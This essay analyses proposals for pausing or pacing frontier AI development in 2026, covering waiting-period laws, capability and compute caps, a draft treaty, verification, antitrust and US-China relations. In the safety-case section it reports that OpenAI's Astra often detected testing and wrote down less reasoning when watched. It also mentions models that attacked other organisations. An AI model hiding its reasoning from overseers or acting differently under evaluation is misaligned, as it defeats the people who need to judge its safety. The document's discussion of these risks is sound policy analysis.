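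The S-1 may not fully reflect Anthropic's views. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to sound normal and played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's announcement of a longer minimum delay after the listing fits that view, though the cost of the delay to the company won't be clear until well into 2027.

How much Anthropic would lose by pausing also depends on whether it needs to be ahead of its rivals to influence them. Amodei argues that the leading company has the most influence over how others behave, which gives Anthropic a safety reason to stay ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that a company in second place can still set an example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy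 also works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. If the difference is small, Anthropic could pause for longer without losing much of the influence it says it is racing for.

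## Could a better-designed AI pause hold?

In each AI pause of 2026, the company that stopped also chose when to restart, and no rival had to join it. By the start of December, several groups had proposed rules that would cover competitors together and let outsiders check on them. The groups disagree on what "pacing" AI would involve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will later adopt a flawed version of pacing unless its advocates work out now how to define and enforce it.

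### The main designs

Amodei opposes a pause because of authoritarian states, and also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. He instead wants the law to make companies wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and the government could also block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for careless harm, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes.

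OpenAI wants all developers to accept limits on AI capability that would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next token. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives figures from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On OpenAI's test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the number of options fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at about 2.0 options. Developers would stop at an agreed level until they had better ways to monitor AI, but OpenAI's essay doesn't specify a number, an enforcer or a penalty.

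Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would have the United States resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. One deal they would seek is their Plan A, which includes a verified pause by both countries from 2035 to 2040. That is much longer than the pause in Gan's main example, which holds for about 19 months.

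The most demanding design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

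By a rough calculation, 16 chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so cheating with a hidden cluster of that size would be slow. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the upper threshold would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ calculations today, some 60 times what DeepSeek-R1 took. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

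| Design | What stops | Who checks | What ends it | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | Early use of much more capable models in AI research; models whose safeguards fall short | Embedded evaluators, licensed testers, a government agency | Each wait expires; safeguards catch up | The government can block its models |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Progress past an agreed level of capability | Not specified | Better monitoring of AI behaviour | Not specified |
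| The early pause that Lifland wants | American AI research and development | Not specified | A deal with China, or failed talks | If China races on, the United States resumes and tries to slow it |
| Plan A | Frontier development in both countries | Both countries | A date, 2040 | In Gan's model, the other country restarts |
| The treaty of Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States, China and a technical body | Proven safety methods, possibly after decades | Sanctions, then disruption of its AI projects |

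Gan's model suggests that countries that greatly fear a race may not punish a cheating country by joining the race themselves. The treaty's penalties address this problem, because those countries could still impose sanctions on the cheat or sabotage its data centres. They would have to be careful, because sabotage against a nuclear power could start a war.

### Compute limits or safety-based thresholds?

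Amodei and OpenAI would slow development when safeguards fall behind what models can do. The AI Futures Project would cut the inputs to AI research now, whether or not current models are dangerous.

A common form of the safety-based approach requires a company to make a *safety case*, which has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the case fails, the company has to stop development. In principle, this delays only dangerous work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make judgments without a principled basis, under great pressure to let work continue. Companies would therefore probably carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

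The tests of OpenAI's Astra support his concern. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

Westover also thinks safety cases would stop companies too late, because a thief could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for it, before its developer asked to deploy the model. He adds that rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop when things get dangerous, but they can see the sacrifice a company makes by stopping now. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows why rivals might doubt such promises.

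A compute limit is simpler to state. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, label it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. The paper's example company spends 64% of its compute on capability research. The proposal would cap that share at 15% and move the excess to uses such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid AI progress by a year.

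Growth in compute could explain a delay of about that length. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves a company with slightly less than a quarter of its research compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, its research compute returns to its old level after about 12 and a half months. A cap on the share of compute therefore delays research growth without stopping it. To gain more time, the government would have to keep lowering the cap or limit total compute as well.

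Compute limits also require a boundary between safety and capability research, but many experiments improve both, and a company under a cap would want to label those as safety work. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capability as capability research, though they admit many edge cases. Despite the AI Futures Project's earlier objection to fixed compute limits, Westover prefers to start early because he fears that a late slowdown might not take effect quickly enough.

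OpenAI's capability threshold might miss some of the danger. Pachocki acknowledges that letting models reason step by step makes them more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a company could stop at the agreed level and still build much more dangerous systems. Developers also test on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from internal code that its rivals don't have, so a shared limit would need a common test that nobody had trained on.

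Governments could start by requiring the audited records, whichever rule they chose. A waiting period is hard to enforce if a company can hide the jobs in which its newest model did research, and so is a ban on training a dangerous model if the company can hide the training run.

### A rival 6 to 12 months behind

The usual objection to American restraint is that China would take the lead. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a lead of 6 to 7 months based on public releases, and adds about 2 months because American companies hold back their best models for longer.

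ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put them 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers close half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models. Chinese developers would have less to copy during a slowdown.

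The American compute advantage also leaves room for a cap on capability research. If both sides were spending 64% of their compute on this research and the Americans cut their share to 15%, they would still have nearly four times as much research compute as their Chinese rivals. This argument does not apply to a full stop, because a laboratory that does no research gains nothing from having more chips. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

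American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow. But China would then depend less on American progress, so an American pause would slow China less.

Whether an American law would be enough depends on how much time safety research needs. If the United States slowed down alone, it might gain much of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. But Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. If he is right, the United States would probably need a deal with China.

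### Checking without learning too much

A deal with China would need verification. Amodei has suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, which capped missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles but can't tell whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to go inside data centres or rely on equipment there.

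Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain why states often refuse such access. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their own side win a war. If every arrangement that would expose cheating would also reveal too much of military value, the states keep racing even though both would prefer a deal. In AI, an inspector might learn where the data centres are, how well they are guarded and which algorithms run there.

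The best reply is to ask narrower questions, such as how many chips a site has and whether those chips are training a model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices will eventually show what the chips are doing. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access. They concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would be more intrusive. Inspectors would have to confirm that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so they would have to learn something about those methods. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a government could hide a few dozen researchers more easily than a large data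 centre.

Inspections within one country are easier, because an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and a court can enforce it. Larsen and Dean propose publishing only the share of compute that goes to each broad use. OpenAI published its perplexity figures despite their commercial sensitivity, so companies may tolerate more openness than they usually admit. But American auditors could not reassure Beijing, which would suspect them of helping American companies cheat.

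### Is it legal for laboratories to slow down together?

Competing companies that agree to slow down may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal, and a safety motive is unlikely to change that. If the limit is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. A joint promise to slow down could count as a bare agreement. Companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each set its own timetable, though existing laws that protect joint research offer only partial protection.

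Lawyers disagree about how courts would see a joint slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, thinks the laboratories have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have talked about writing safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

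In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

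Officials have offered more limited help. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division invited the laboratories to bring him specific concerns, and that the department was considering new guidance. Companies can already ask the department to review a plan in advance. A 2014 statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop systems or when to release them. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

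Merely supporting a slowdown in public has brought legal trouble. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. A company that pauses alone needs no agreement, so it runs much less legal risk, but it would be wise not to discuss the dates of its pause with rivals beforehand.

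A law that ordered every developer to wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a deal with each other. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby jointly for a law. Such a law would be hard to pass, though. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs, but President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. With 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, the Democrats would need up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override.

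### Who pays for a slowdown?

Ferguson's remark about moats reflects a wider suspicion that the leading companies want rules because they would keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the incumbents can afford large legal teams and would write the rules themselves. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

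Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would exempt smaller companies. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, The Decoder reports. This would spare start-ups the paperwork but would not help a company that had grown just large enough to threaten the leaders.

The designs also affect incumbents differently. A ceiling on capability, like the one in the 2023 open letter, mainly holds back the leader. A waiting period also holds the leader back somewhat, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. A percentage cap on research compute preserves the advantage of whoever owns the most chips. The draft treaty would probably protect incumbents most, since people could keep using existing models but no newcomer could train one on the same scale.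 If the suspicion that leading laboratories want rules that protect their own position is right, they should prefer the last two designs. Yet Amodei and OpenAI are asking for a waiting period and a ceiling, which would hold the leader back more.

A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI for everyone else. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, give new cures and abundant robotic labour as examples. They still want the government to prepare now for a possible slowdown, using measures that would do little harm if the dangers proved exaggerated.

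Nick Bostrom presents a stronger version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so they could rationally accept a considerable risk to get it sooner.

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, then by a rough calculation a one-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A first year of delay that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would easily meet this threshold, but a tenth year that cut it from 3% to 2.8% would not. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent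 those generations from ever existing.

Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Scher and colleagues think a late pause is too dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would also have to control how people use it, which would require far more intrusive inspections than limiting training. They disagree mainly about whether developers would recognise the right moment to stop. The laboratories' record in 2026 is not encouraging, as OpenAI began its pauses that summer only after its models had attacked other organisations.

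### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Axios reported that they would also hold a regular dialogue on the subject. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. None of these measures limits what AI systems either country may train or how much compute it may use.

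Amodei's plan for cooperation with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The first is the easiest because neither country gains much from letting terrorists build such weapons. Only the third level, the speed limit, and the fourth, the full pause, are known to slow the race directly.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems ready for a better-designed pause. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) says China has rejected calls to slow down.

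Export controls on chips can lengthen the American lead and make a slowdown safer for the United States, which perhaps makes an agreement easier. They also make an agreement harder, because they give China a reason to suspect that the slowdown is a way to keep it behind. Amodei wants tighter controls alongside talks, and Wiblin thinks they would strengthen the American negotiating position. The New Indian Express draws the opposite lesson from the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard stops racing when it sees the danger as greater, not when it has fewer chips.

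When Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, American officials saw it as a publicity stunt by a country that had already finished its testing. China could see an early American pause the same way if the United States was ahead and kept tightening the supply of chips, as it did on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A pause that Chinese inspectors could check would be more persuasive, but American companies would have to let the inspectors in before China had promised anything.

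Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include the incident hotline. The drawback of going slowly is that the two countries will own more chips each year, and better algorithms will let a smaller hidden cluster do the same work.
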